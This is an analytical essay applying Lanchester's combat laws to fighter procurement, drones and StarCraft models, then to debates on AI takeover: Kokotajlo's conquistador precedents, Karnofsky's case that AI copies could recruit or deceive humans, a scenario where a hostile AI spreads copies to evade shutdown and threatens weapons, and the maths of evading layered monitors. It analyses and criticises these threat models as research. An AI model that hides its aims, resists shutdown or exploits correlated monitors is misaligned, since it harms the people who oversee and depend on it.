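If a better aircraft costs five times as much, the same budget buys a fifth as many, so the better aircraft is worth buying only if its strength multiplier is more than 5. The multiplier needed to justify a new fighter has risen quickly. CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law* recounts that in 1979 Norman Augustine, a US defence official, found that the cost of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. He joked that by 2054 the entire defence budget would buy one aircraft.

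Autonomous weapons, which can operate with little or no human control, might reverse this trend. Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) make this case in *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, a RAND report. The four competitions are quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber attack against cyber defence. On the first, they conclude that AI will help the side with larger numbers. Their evidence includes the record of a German jet in 1945 and the price of a robotic aircraft today.

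### The jet that was nine times as lethal

The Messerschmitt 262, a German jet fighter, entered service in 1944 and was much faster than any Allied fighter. Heitzenrater and colleagues looked at two days in 1945 on which the Americans flew 1,415 sorties (each one flight by one aircraft) and the Germans flew 92. They estimated that the jet was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D Mustang, a propeller-driven fighter. Under the square law, the number of Mustangs needed to offset one jet is the square root of that ratio, so three would be enough.

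ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, a summary of the report, adds that 9 to 1 is probably about the largest advantage anyone can expect over a sophisticated enemy. In its example, 300 excellent robotic fighters lose to 950 cheaper ones, because 9 × 300² is 810,000 and 950² is 902,500. But ScienceBlog wrongly says that each excellent fighter kills nine enemies for every one lost. Nine is the attrition-rate advantage, and against so many opponents the better side's loss-exchange ratio would start at only 2.8. Over the whole battle, it would lose all 300 aircraft and destroy about 646.

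A multiplier of 3 is higher than most of Dupuy's, but the evidence for it is thin. With only 92 German sorties, a few more losses on either side would change the result noticeably. The number of American sorties matters even more. If Heitzenrater and colleagues used the standard definition of an attrition-rate advantage, a figure of 9 at odds of 15 to 1 means that the Germans lost about 1.7 jets for each American aircraft they shot down. The jets have a calculated advantage only because they faced so many opponents, and many of the 1,415 American flights may never have come near a jet. If only a third did, the advantage falls to 3 and the multiplier to 1.7.

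The jets also mainly attacked heavy bombers, which are easier to hit than Mustangs, so their successes are weak evidence of how they would do against fighters. Other problems push the estimate the opposite way, because well-trained pilots with safe airfields would have got more out of the same aircraft. The historian Alfred Price, in *The Messerschmitt 262 Jet Fighter*, describes how Allied pilots waited above German airfields to catch the jets at low speed. In October 1944 an American pilot dived on two that had just taken off and shot both down. German training was also poor. One pilot who converted to the jet in early 1945 had a single afternoon of classroom instruction.

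The square law may not apply either. If these battles followed the linear law, the Americans needed nine Mustangs per jet instead of three. The 9 to 1 ratio is also not an established upper limit. History Guild's *Frederick Lanchester and why quantity has a quality all of its own* discusses an earlier RAND analysis in which American aircraft had a 27 to 1 advantage over Chinese ones, which China's numbers still offset. At 27 to 1, the multiplier would be 5.2 under the square law.

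### What a cheap robot has to be worth

Heitzenrater and colleagues estimate that a J-20, China's most advanced crewed fighter in service, costs about 4.7 times as much as a simple robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. Under the square law, each J-20 would need an attrition-rate advantage of 4.7², or about 22, to be the better purchase for the same money. That is more than twice the advantage they calculated for the Me 262.

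The result depends heavily on the exponent k (1 under the linear law, 2 under the square law). The table assumes that a J-20 has the same ninefold advantage over the robot that the Me 262 supposedly had over the Mustang.

| k | Advantage a J-20 needs to justify its price | Robots that match one J-20 if its advantage is 9 | Cost of those robots, as a share of one J-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 | 9 | 191% |
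| 1.5 | 10 | 4.3 | 92% |
| 2 | 22 | 3 | 64% |

The robots are the better purchase if k is above about 1.4, and the J-20 is better if k is lower. Tests on historical battles put k between 1 and 2, so they don't show which is the better purchase.

Prices are uncertain as well. The US Air Force is developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft, jet drones that will fly alongside crewed fighters. According to CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat*, Frank Kendall, a former Secretary of the Air Force, estimated that one would cost $25–30 million, about a tenth of the first estimate for a new crewed fighter. If that fighter faced ten drones, it would need a 100-fold advantage in quality under the square law. But an F-35, the main American stealth fighter, costs roughly $80 million, about three times as much as the drone, so it would need a 7- to 10-fold advantage, which looks achievable.

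The purchase price doesn't reflect all of the robots' savings. They need no cockpit, ejection seat or life support, and ScienceBlog notes that an air force could store them for years like missiles, with only occasional tests. Live in the Future's *The Pentagon Is Building $25 Million Fighter Jets Designed to Die* puts the cost of training one American fighter pilot at about $11 million over three to four years.

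It also leaves out costs that robots share with crewed aircraft, such as missiles, fuel and communications. If these add half the price of a robot to the cost of every aircraft, crewed or robotic, the cost ratio falls from 4.7 to about 3.5, and the advantage the J-20 needs falls from 22 to 12.

### Battles between software-controlled armies

Video games offer a cleaner way to estimate k than history does. The units have known strengths, follow orders exactly and don't panic, and researchers can run as many battles as they like. *Using Lanchester Attrition Laws for Combat Prediction in StarCraft* (Stanescu, Barriga and Buro, 2015) fits a general version of Lanchester's equations to a science-fiction war game. It first sets each unit's strength to the rate at which it does damage times the damage it can absorb, then adjusts these values to fit the results of past battles.

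In simulated battles, the exponent that worked best on average was about 1.56, close to the 1.6 in RAND's theatre models and the 1.5 from Italy in the Second World War. At 1.56, robots with a total cost of 87% of a J-20's would match it if its quality advantage over each robot were 9.

Stanescu and colleagues then tested how well their model predicted the winners of 500 new battles. The armies included up to seven types of unit, all following the same simple targeting rules. The model was right in 89.8% of battles after learning from 10 and in 93.2% after learning from 500. An older model, in which ten soldiers were worth exactly ten times as much as one, got 83.0% and 91.2% on a somewhat easier set of battles.

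The older model also picked winners well, so accuracy in picking winners is weak evidence for any particular exponent. Many pairs of randomly generated armies are so unequal that almost any sensible formula will pick the winner. The exponent of 1.56 is also an average over units that fight hand to hand and units that shoot from a distance, so an air battle fought entirely with missiles might have a different exponent.

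The researchers also put the model into UAlbertaBot, a program that plays StarCraft, and used it to decide when to attack or retreat. The program played 200 games against each of six strong opponents.

| How the program predicted battles | Games won |
|---|---|
| Detailed simulation of each fight | 60.8% |
| Lanchester model with standard unit strengths | 63.9% |
| Lanchester model with strengths learned for each opponent | 69.7% |

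The first gain is small enough to be partly luck. Most of the second gain came from games against one opponent, MooseBot, where the win rate rose from 69% to 93%. Even so, a formula with one exponent did at least as well as a full simulation, although it ignored terrain, unit positions and support between units, such as medics healing soldiers.

*Combat Models for RTS Games* (2016) presents three models for predicting what is left of each army after a StarCraft battle. One combines the square law with a rule for which enemies each side shoots first, which Stanescu and colleagues had earlier identified as an unsolved problem. Choosing targets well can make the same units more effective, much as force employment does in real armies.

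### What could make numbers count for less

Better aircraft gain most when they can shoot from outside their enemies' range. Suppose 100 crewed fighters face 470 robots, and each fighter carries six missiles, half of which hit. If the fighters can fire all their missiles before the robots get close enough to shoot back, they destroy 300 robots without loss but have none left for the other 170. Even if every missile hit, the fighters could destroy at most 600 robots in one flight. Lanchester's equations leave out this ammunition limit.

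Defences can favour either quality or numbers. In the naval officer Wayne Hughes's salvo equations, damage depends on how many missiles get past the defence. If ten ships can each stop 20 drones, an attack by 200 drones achieves nothing, but an attack by 250 scores 50 hits. Defences that stop drones one at a time therefore favour an attacker who can send enough to overwhelm them.

A weapon that kills many drones at once, such as a powerful microwave beam, has the opposite effect. Let B be the number of defending units and R the number of drones. The drones still aim at individual defenders, but each defender now destroys more drones when more are within its beam:

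dB/dt = −rR

dR/dt = −bBR

Dividing and integrating as before gives

bB²/2 − rR = constant

The defenders' strength still grows with the square of their numbers, while the drones' strength grows only in proportion to theirs. If the swarm doubles in size, the defenders need only 41% more units to match it, rather than the twice as many they would need under the ordinary square law. The drones can limit this effect by spreading out or attacking from several directions.

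Jamming and software faults can make it wrong to count every robot as a separate fighter. If each of 950 robots has an independent 10% chance of failing, about 95 will fail and the rest can carry on. If they all run the same software and the enemy has a 10% chance of finding a fault that disables it, the average loss is the same, but there is a 10% chance of losing the use of the whole force. Adding robots that run the same software does not reduce that risk. Jamming can also cut many robots off from their operators at once. More autonomy would help with this but would make each robot depend more on its software.

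According to ScienceBlog, Heitzenrater and colleagues expect AI to favour cyber defence by helping programmers write code with fewer flaws, though AI systems would also give attackers a new target. A country could reduce the risk by using several different software systems, but it would lose some of the savings from mass production.

They also expect AI to help forces hide. Their "fog of war machines" would coordinate decoys, false radio traffic and movements timed to avoid satellites. This would probably favour numbers, because a side with a few excellent weapons has few shots to spare. If half of its targets are decoys that it can't tell from real aircraft, its attrition-rate advantage halves.

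One of their arguments for hiding is less convincing, because a problem that is very hard in the worst case can still be easy enough in most cases. They note that combining data from many sensors is NP-hard, meaning that no known method is guaranteed to solve every large case quickly. Stanescu and colleagues point out that predicting who will survive even a small StarCraft fight is at least as hard in general, yet their simple formula picked the winner more than 90% of the time. This argument for hiding is stronger if the enemy can deliberately create the hard cases, as a good deception plan would try to do.

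### Many cheap weapons, a few advanced ones, or both

The political scientist Michael Horowitz uses the term "precise mass" for large numbers of cheap weapons that can hit individual targets. In the past, cheap weapons such as unguided rockets were mostly inaccurate, and accurate ones such as cruise missiles were too expensive to use in large numbers. One-way attack drones are both cheap and accurate, so a force can use many of them for aimed fire, where numbers count most.

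An article in War on the Rocks made a similar case for autonomous weapons with figures from the Second World War. By 1944 the Allies were building over 51,000 tanks a year to Germany's 17,800, and over 167,000 aircraft to the Axis total of just under 68,000. If all of these had met in one battle under the square law, each German tank would have had to be about 8 times as effective as an Allied one for the two sides to be equal, and each Axis aircraft about 6 times. The article suggests that the United States could have both better technology and larger numbers if autonomy makes each weapon cheap enough.

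Large forces are also easier to hit. The U.S. Army War College's *Drones and the Changing Character of War* argues that armies still need mass to take and hold ground, but that cheap drones will kill troops who gather. Forces must therefore spread out, come together quickly to attack, and spread out again. In *The Art of Swarming*, Jensen (2026) thinks swarms of drones can make attacking practical again, provided commanders have a clear plan for using them. The two views are compatible, because a commander can risk massing drones where massed soldiers would be killed.

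The case for advanced weapons rests partly on effects not included in a count of losses. CSBA's *Quality Has a Quality All Its Own* defends superior weapons on the grounds that they cause "virtual attrition", the fighting power an enemy loses by having to guard against them. For example, a Mustang patrolling over a German airfield in case jets took off could not escort bombers at the same time, even if no jet appeared. Cheap drones can also cause virtual attrition, though, by forcing an enemy to guard every road and depot within their range.

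The Mitchell Institute (2020), which studies air power, recommended that the Air Force buy large numbers of low-cost drones to supplement its stealth fighters. It argued that the drones' small payloads made them most useful for jamming, reconnaissance and communications. In those roles, they are valuable because they make each fighter more effective, so comparing the two as alternatives gives the wrong answer. A mixed force also makes sense when k is unknown, because it is less likely to fail disastrously whichever law applies.

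American plans for 2026 and beyond are mixed in this way. Live in the Future reports that the Air Force wants more than 150 Collaborative Combat Aircraft by the end of the decade and eventually 1,000, all to fly with crewed fighters. They cost $25 million or more each, which is cheap only compared with fighters. *From Slogan to Standard* (Benitez, 2026) traces the phrase "affordable mass" to a 2021 proposal about munitions, which the Air Force adopted two years later, and argues that the Pentagon needs to define it. Without a price limit, a service can keep adding features until the aircraft are too expensive to buy in large numbers.

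Combat in 2026 has not settled whether autonomous weapons favour quality or numbers. Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that American air power failed against Iran even with the help of AI. That argument is about whether bombing can win a war, and it does not show whether more or better aircraft would have helped.

The US military also has trouble turning plans into working forces. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, uses autonomous drones to illustrate eight bottlenecks that slow the military's adoption of AI. Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution*, a RAND paper on the Pentagon's drive for "drone dominance", say that the Pentagon's culture has to become more agile and innovative. Factory output alone is a poor guide to strength. Price reports that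 German factories had delivered more than 500 Me 262s by January 1945, but only about 60 were serving with operational units, and none of those was a day fighter.

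## What does the debate on AI takeover draw from outnumbered conquerors?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, disputes a common view that numbers would protect the world from a hostile AI system. On this view, if one system tried to take over, others almost as capable would combine against it and win. Kokotajlo bases part of his case on three small groups of European soldiers who took large territories or trade routes in the sixteenth century.

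### Why a slightly better AI system might lose

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues against critics of a scenario imagined by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In that scenario, a single project's AI improves so quickly that it gains a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate everyone else even if they combined. As Kokotajlo summarizes their view, the critics reply that technology rarely advances in such jumps, and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expect something more like the Industrial Revolution, in which many countries advanced together by trading and stealing technology. They also expect coalitions to hold back whoever is in front.

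People who hold this view often cite Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano argues that before any AI system can easily overpower humanity with exotic new technology, slightly weaker systems will either have killed people by more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human research. He also argues that developers constantly train AI systems to do impressive things, which works against any system that hides its abilities. He expects governments to respond strongly to a developer who secretly tried to take over the world.

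But Christiano doesn't think having many AI systems makes the world safe. In the same post, he says there is a good chance of an abrupt coup in which AI systems permanently disempower humans. He objects to the idea of a lone AI far ahead of everything else, but that objection doesn't rule out several systems taking over together.

Matthew Barnett, who also writes about AI forecasting, points out that a single country, company or person rarely holds more than 80% of the power or wealth in its field, and he expects AI systems to follow the same pattern. He thinks they might become better at cooperating, but only gradually, so people would have time to notice and respond. Copies of one model might not share aims, especially after further training. Even a system that could win a war might prefer to trade, because war is wasteful and risky. Barnett put the chance of a catastrophic takeover in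 the next 50 years at perhaps 10%.

This argument depends heavily on what AI systems are compared with. Humans dominate other species, and AI systems might come to differ from humans more than companies differ from each other. A system that expected to control the resources of the solar system might also regard the losses from a war on Earth as trivial.

Millidge (2026), in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, thinks a balance among several AI systems is more likely than rule by one, but that the outcome would depend on whether cyberwarfare favors attackers or defenders, how well information campaigns work, and how far an AI can improve itself.

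Another version of the argument is that weaker systems may be everywhere by the time a brilliant one appears, because running a model takes much less computing power than training it. One commentator estimated that the first brilliant system would be outnumbered 70 trillion to one, or about 10,000 weaker assistants for every person on Earth. That estimate ignores the limited supply of computer chips. If the leading system had a fifth of the world's AI computing power and each of its copies needed three times as much as a rival's, its copies would be outnumbered 12 to 1. If it had half the computing power, the ratio would fall to 3 to 1.

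### Cortés, Pizarro and Albuquerque

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) argues that a force can take over without being stronger than everyone else combined. The three conquerors began with a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they attacked and quarrelled among themselves. In his view, their technology, strategy and diplomacy were better than their enemies', but not enormously so.

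Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. The Aztec empire had several million people, and more than 200,000 lived in its island capital, Tenochtitlan. On the way there, Cortés fought the Tlaxcalans, old enemies of the Aztecs, and then persuaded them to join him. The Aztec emperor, Moctezuma, let him into the city. Cortés took Moctezuma hostage and tried to rule through him.

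The expedition was illegal, and the Spanish governor of Cuba sent a force about twice as large as Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés left 200 men in the capital, Tenochtitlan, surprised and defeated the newcomers on the coast, and took the survivors into his own army. In the summer of 1520, the people of Tenochtitlan rose against the Spaniards and drove them out with heavy losses.

Cortés recovered in Tlaxcala and built a larger coalition. Some city-states joined him, others stayed loyal to the Aztecs, and a few changed sides more than once. By Kokotajlo's figures, Cortés began the final assault in May 1521 with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies, against between 80,000 and 300,000 Aztec warriors. He also had 13 boats, which helped him cut off Tenochtitlan. The city fell in August, and the Spaniards later broke their treaties with their native allies.

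Francisco Pizarro had 168 soldiers when he met the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, at Cajamarca in Peru in November 1532. Atahualpa had just won a civil war against his brother, and his army of tens of thousands was camped nearby. But he came to the meeting with several thousand attendants, most of them unarmed. Pizarro's men ambushed the group and captured Atahualpa. The army did not attack, perhaps because it feared for his life.

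Pizarro gave orders through his hostage for several months, then killed him and took the capital, Cuzco, with the help of Inca allies. The Spaniards installed a new emperor, Manco Inca, who later rebelled. He destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. The last Inca stronghold fell in 1572.

Afonso de Albuquerque set out to control the trade of the Indian Ocean for Portugal by seizing the ocean's most important ports. He usually had about a thousand soldiers, and some of the ports had more cannons than he did. He took Goa, Malacca and Hormuz between 1510 and 1515. Kokotajlo says the plan was complete by 1513, but Albuquerque failed that year to capture Aden, which guarded the entrance to the Red Sea.

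Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors would have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He thinks the Europeans' other advantage was experience. Spain had already conquered the Canary Islands and much of the Caribbean, and the Portuguese had spent decades seizing ports and building forts around Africa. Pizarro knew how Cortés had captured Moctezuma, while the Incas apparently knew nothing about it.

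To show that he did not pick three lucky winners, Kokotajlo also argues, wrongly, that the conquistadors had few failures. Pánfilo de Narváez, who commanded the force that Cortés defeated on the coast, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528, and only four of them reached Mexico. The Maya had no single emperor to capture, and their last independent kingdom survived until 1697. So the record gives less support to the idea that a small edge reliably brings success. It also suggests that a divided enemy can be harder to conquer than a centralised empire, even though division helped Cortés find allies.

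### How much was due to disease?

Barnett objected that Kokotajlo had left out the main cause, disease. People in the Americas had no immunity to smallpox and other illnesses that Europeans brought. A few years before Pizarro arrived, an epidemic, probably smallpox, killed the Inca emperor Huayna Capac and his heir, and their deaths set off the civil war. Smallpox also killed Moctezuma's successor in late 1520, a few months before the final assault on Tenochtitlan.

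Kokotajlo gave three answers to the objection that disease explains these conquests. First, disease played no part in Albuquerque's success. Second, it killed many of Cortés's native allies, so it weakened both sides. Third, even if disease had reduced Aztec and Inca strength by 90%, the Spaniards would still have faced enormous odds. He argued that if a small force could conquer a region 10,000 times its size with the help of disease, it could still conquer one 1,000 times its size without it.

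Barnett replied that power doesn't fall in proportion to population. If 90% of a country's people die, its government and army may collapse, leaving it with much less than a tenth of its former strength. This is a good objection to Kokotajlo's arithmetic, but it doesn't fit the siege of Tenochtitlan very well. The Aztecs chose a new emperor after the epidemic and defended the city for nearly three months, so they still had a working army.

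The order of events in Mexico partly supports both sides. Cortés captured Moctezuma and controlled the capital for months before smallpox reached it, so he got a long way without help from disease. But the Aztecs drove him out before the epidemic, and he took the city only afterwards. Kokotajlo at first cautioned that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the caveat after reading more history. From one of those books, he concluded that Cortés would have had more than a 10% chance without the epidemic, and possibly more than 50%. Even at the higher figure, disease would have mattered a great deal.

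### Was the technological gap small?

The historian Matthew Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003), attributes most of the Spanish success to disease, divisions among native peoples, and steel weapons. He thinks Cortés and Pizarro would probably have failed if any one of these had been missing. His account supports Kokotajlo's claim that technology alone was not enough, but it conflicts with Kokotajlo's view that the conquests did not depend on disease.

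The gap in weapons was also larger in the Americas than Kokotajlo's summary suggests. Aztec swords had blades of obsidian, a volcanic glass that cut well but worked badly against metal armour and broke on steel. Neither the Aztecs nor the Incas had horses, and at first they had no good way to stop a cavalry charge. After further reading, Kokotajlo ranked horses as the Spaniards' most important technology, followed by steel armour, steel weapons and guns. He added that Cortés might not have won without his boats.

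The gap was much smaller in the Indian Ocean, where Albuquerque's enemies also had guns, but his aims were also more limited. J. C. Sharman, in *Empires of the Weak* (2019), argues that Europeans had no general military superiority in Asia at this time. They could hold ports partly because the rulers of the great land empires cared little about the sea.

| | Cortés | Pizarro | Albuquerque |
|---|---|---|---|
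| European soldiers | about 500 at landing, 1,000 at the final assault | 168 at Cajamarca | usually about 1,000 |
| Gap in weapons | Large | Large | Small on land, larger at sea |
| Help from disease | Yes, before the final assault | Yes, before he arrived | None |
| Local allies | 80,000–200,000 | Inca factions and subject peoples | Some, varying by port |
| What he took | An empire | An empire, with resistance until 1572 | Several ports |

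None of the three conquered an empire with only a modest advantage in weapons and no help from disease. Albuquerque's case is the best evidence that disease was unnecessary, but he didn't conquer an empire. Cortés and Pizarro did, but they had much better weapons and arrived during or just before a disaster. Kokotajlo's cases show that a small force can sometimes gain control of a much larger population, but they are weaker evidence that a small advantage is enough.

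### Allies as a substitute for strength

We can't work out from these conquests how many Aztecs or Incas one Spaniard could match in battle. Spaniards made up only about 1% of Cortés's army at Tenochtitlan, and the rest were native allies. If we count only the Spaniards, they were outnumbered by between 80 and 300 to one, and under the square law each would have needed to inflict losses at 6,400 to 90,000 times the rate of each Aztec. If we include the allies, the odds were somewhere between 3.7 to 1 against Cortés and 2.5 to 1 in his favour. In the worst case, each of his soldiers would have needed to inflict losses at about 14 times the rate of each Aztec, and in the best case his army could have won with soldiers a sixth as effective as the Aztecs.

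At Cajamarca, the square-law formula divides by zero because no Spanish soldier is known to have died in the ambush. The one-sided losses show the value of deceiving an enemy leader who brings unarmed men to a meeting, but they are almost no evidence of how Pizarro's soldiers would have done against the army outside.

Cortés won largely by changing who fought on which side. A force that changes sides both weakens the enemy and strengthens its new allies. Suppose again that Blue has 100 soldiers and faces ten rivals with 100 each, and that, as a rough approximation, the strengths of allied forces add up. For an even fight, Blue needs a strength multiplier of 10 − k if k rivals stay neutral, and 10 − 2k if they join Blue.

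| Rivals that Blue wins over | Multiplier needed if they join Blue | Multiplier needed if they stay neutral |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 9 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

With four allies, Blue needs a multiplier of 2, about what Dupuy measured for Israel against Egypt. With five, its allies can match the remaining rivals without Blue's help. Good diplomacy can therefore make up for much less fighting ability, and an observer who compares only each rival's starting strength will miss this effect.

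An AI system might not find allies as easily as Cortés did. The Tlaxcalans had fought the Aztecs for generations and had good reason to see them as a greater threat than the Spanish. People who expect AI systems or governments to combine against the leader assume that they will agree on which party is most dangerous. They might not agree if two of them are already enemies and the leading AI offers to help one of them win. But a system that had openly tried to seize power would have much more trouble finding allies.

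Kokotajlo's explanation also relies on the conquerors' experience, but no AI system will have taken over the world before. Kokotajlo suggests that greater intelligence might substitute for experience. That is possible, but the conquistadors are not evidence for it, since nobody thinks they won by being more intelligent than the Aztecs. Unlike the Aztecs, the people resisting a takeover could also ask their own AI systems for advice.

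Kokotajlo suggests that a human faction with AI advisers might defeat its rivals, after which the advisers could become the real rulers. In that case, the AI would begin with a government's soldiers and legal authority on its side, so its own military strength would matter much less.

### Could a lead of a few months be enough?

Kokotajlo's earlier article relies on a lead in time instead of diplomacy. He accepts Christiano's prediction that AI progress will resemble the Industrial Revolution but run 10 to 100 times faster. He argues that, on several occasions in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, he gives the Germany of 1939 about a 90% chance against everyone in 1910. At 10 to 100 times the speed, 30 years of progress would take between about four months and three years. On these assumptions, Kokotajlo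 saw at least a 30% chance that one AI project would gain the ability to take over.

He also explains how a project could get ahead without innovating faster than everyone else combined. Suppose a leading project makes 12 discoveries a month and keeps them secret, while nine rivals make 10 each and publish them. After ten months, each rival can use 900 discoveries. The leader can use those 900 plus its own 120, although it made less than an eighth of all the discoveries. If discoveries also speed up later research, its lead grows faster.

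The result reverses if the nine rivals share their discoveries only with each other, because they then have 900 and the leader has 120. Kokotajlo thinks such a coalition would be hard to organise, because AI research depends on a few talented people talking face to face. He adds that a successful coalition would itself be a project with a decisive advantage. That may be true, but in saying so he concedes his opponents' main point that weaker rivals can win by combining.

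The historical comparison is hard to apply to recent estimates of the likely lead because they are so short. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo discussed a possible lead of three to six months over any serious competitor. For a six-month lead to equal 30 years of industrial progress, progress would have to be 60 times as fast, and for a three-month lead, 120 times. The 2019 article treats six months as equal to 15 to 150 years, which implies progress 30 to 300 times as fast, three times the range it starts from.

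Theft could also shorten a lead. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that it was "quite plausible" that China would steal a leading American model. According to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a summary of that interview, he was still worried that a race between the United States and China could end in a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those its developers intended.

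A lead in research also has to last long enough to become physical power. Germany in 1939 had tanks, aircraft and factories as well as better designs. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Kokotajlo said that misaligned AI systems would avoid open conflict while they needed humans to maintain their computers. He guessed that superintelligent systems would need about a year to build a robot economy that could run without people, while the host, Dwarkesh Patel, guessed about ten years. Even one year is longer than a six-month lead, so the leading system would probably have to hide its aims or find human allies in the meantime.

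### What if the AI systems are the larger side?

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), a post on his blog Cold Takes, that AI systems could win by outnumbering people. His argument starts from the fact that training a model takes far more computing power than running it, which is also the starting point for the claim that weaker systems would swamp the leader. Karnofsky estimates that the computers used to train the first human-level system could then run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. That is over 100 times the size of the US armed forces and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population.

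The AI copies could earn money, rent more computers and find ways to run more copies on each, so their number might soon reach billions. They would not need to be more intelligent than humans. People could try to switch off the servers, but Karnofsky expects the AI systems to recruit or deceive humans who would rent property and computers for them. They would then depend on local allies, as the Spanish did in Mexico.

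Karnofsky also answers the objection that many companies and governments would have AI of their own. He argues that separate ownership wouldn't help if the AI systems all wanted something different from what humans want and cooperated to get it. This follows from his premises, but he only assumes the cooperation for the sake of argument. Barnett's doubts about whether copies would act as one group apply here. One AI system might also betray the others for a reward from humans. Some people reply that humans would struggle to make a believable offer of a large share of future resources, which the AI systems could promise each other.

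The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Kokotajlo, combines many of these ideas in a fictional scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026). In the story, three American companies are within a month of each other in AI development in 2027. One company's system, Agent-4, has hostile aims and secretly forms an alliance with the leading Chinese system. After the US government orders its shutdown, Agent-4 spreads copies of itself online and offers its services to countries that fear American dominance. More than a dozen begin to use it, including India, Brazil and Russia.

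Agent-4 behaves much like Cortés, but its coalition is too weak. The two hostile systems estimate their chance of taking over at only 10%, and they know that a better-behaved American system will soon overtake them because it has more computing power. They threaten to use conventional and biological weapons, then settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of space and leaves Earth alone.

The AI Futures Project scenario is a story, so it can't show how likely any of this is, and Kokotajlo comments that its events seem "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". But it does show how both sides of the debate could be partly right. A coalition of governments and a rival AI prevents a takeover, but the hostile systems still get most of what they want because fighting them would kill so many people. Its author thinks the hostile systems would have won outright with more time, because they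 could have kept building whatever weapons were easiest to use and hardest to defend against.

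## Do battlefield estimates apply to one AI system facing many weaker ones?

Under Lanchester's square law, an AI system facing ten rivals of its own size would need a 100-fold attrition-rate advantage over each of them. That figure is meaningful only if a contest between AI systems works like a firefight. The rivals' strengths must add up, and all ten must fight at once. Losses must build up gradually and be the only thing that changes the numbers on either side. A single number must describe how good each system is. The rivals must also share an aim and make their mistakes independently of each other. AI systems break most of these assumptions, which sometimes helps the single system and sometimes helps its rivals.

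### When one success is enough

Breaking into a computer network can be all or nothing, whereas each hit in a firefight removes a little of the enemy's strength. Suppose a network has 20 separate ways in, each guarded by a defence that fails 5% of the time, and the attacker needs only one. All 20 defences hold with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so the attacker succeeds 64% of the time. With 100 ways in, it succeeds more than 99% of the time. Having more machines hurts the defenders here, because each one adds another chance for a defence to fail.

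How the defences are arranged can matter more than how many there are. If the attacker has to get through them one after another, two defences cut its chance of success to 0.25%, and 20 cut it to almost zero.

Ten AI systems might instead watch the same target, with any one of them able to stop an attempt. If each stops 20% of attempts independently of the others, an attempt gets past all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, so together they stop 89%. If all ten miss the same attempts, they stop only 20%, the same as one system. If they behave alike in half of all cases and independently in the other half, they stop 55%. Even 89% is not much protection against an attacker that can keep trying, since at least one of ten different attempts would succeed 68% of the time.

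### Layers, repeated attempts and learning

How many attempts can a layered defence withstand? Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers attackers who must get through n defences, each of which fails with probability p. If they make N independent attempts, the chance that at least one gets through every defence is

1 − (1 − pⁿ)ᴺ

which is roughly N × pⁿ when it is small. In Lohn's example, each defence fails 43% of the time. Ten such defences keep the risk from five attempts at about 0.1%. To keep the same risk against a million attempts, the defender needs 25. So two and a half times as many defences offset 200,000 times as many attempts.

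A small edge in quality compounds in the same way. Suppose one attacker gets through each defence 50% of the time, while weaker attackers manage 43%. The stronger attacker is only 16% better at each step, but it is 20 times as likely to get through 20 defences in one attempt, so it is worth 20 of the weaker attackers. Under the square law, a 16% advantage would offset only 8% more enemies.

Speed can matter even more. Lohn also models defenders who try to catch an intruder before it has passed every layer. If both sides speed up equally, each attack is as likely to succeed as before, but attackers can make more of them. If only the attacker speeds up, each attack is more likely to succeed. With 20 defences, an attacker that takes as long to pass each one as the defender takes on average to detect it has about a 1 in 500 million chance per attack. Doubling the attacker's speed raises that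 chance to about 1 in 22,000.

These calculations assume that the attacker learns nothing from a failed attempt. If each of 15 defences gives way once in 20 tries, an attacker that cannot learn would need about 30 billion billion attempts to get through all of them at once. If each defence stays broken after the first success, it would need only about 285. The defences then only delay the attacker, and the defender has to catch it before it finishes. In Lohn's example, the defender detects 5% of attempts and repairs everything after each detection. A hundred thousand attackers then have less than a 5% combined chance of getting through, and doubling the number of defences cuts this to less than one in ten million.

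Lohn assumes that attackers don't pool what they learn, because the defender might be listening. That is reasonable for rival criminals but doubtful for copies of one AI system, which could easily report to each other. On the other hand, the model doesn't account for the possibility that a repair after one attack may also block other attackers. Either omission could change the result greatly.

### What happens as both sides grow

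Rival AI systems would probably all gain computing power and skill at the same time. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, ask what such growth does if the ratio between the two sides stays the same. In their model of software flaws, the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has not also found. If a program has 100 flaws, of which the attacker finds A and the defender finds D, both at random, the attacker can expect to have

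A × (100 − D) / 100

usable flaws.

| Flaws the defender finds, out of 100 | Usable flaws if the attacker makes the same effort | Usable flaws if the attacker makes twice the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 18 |
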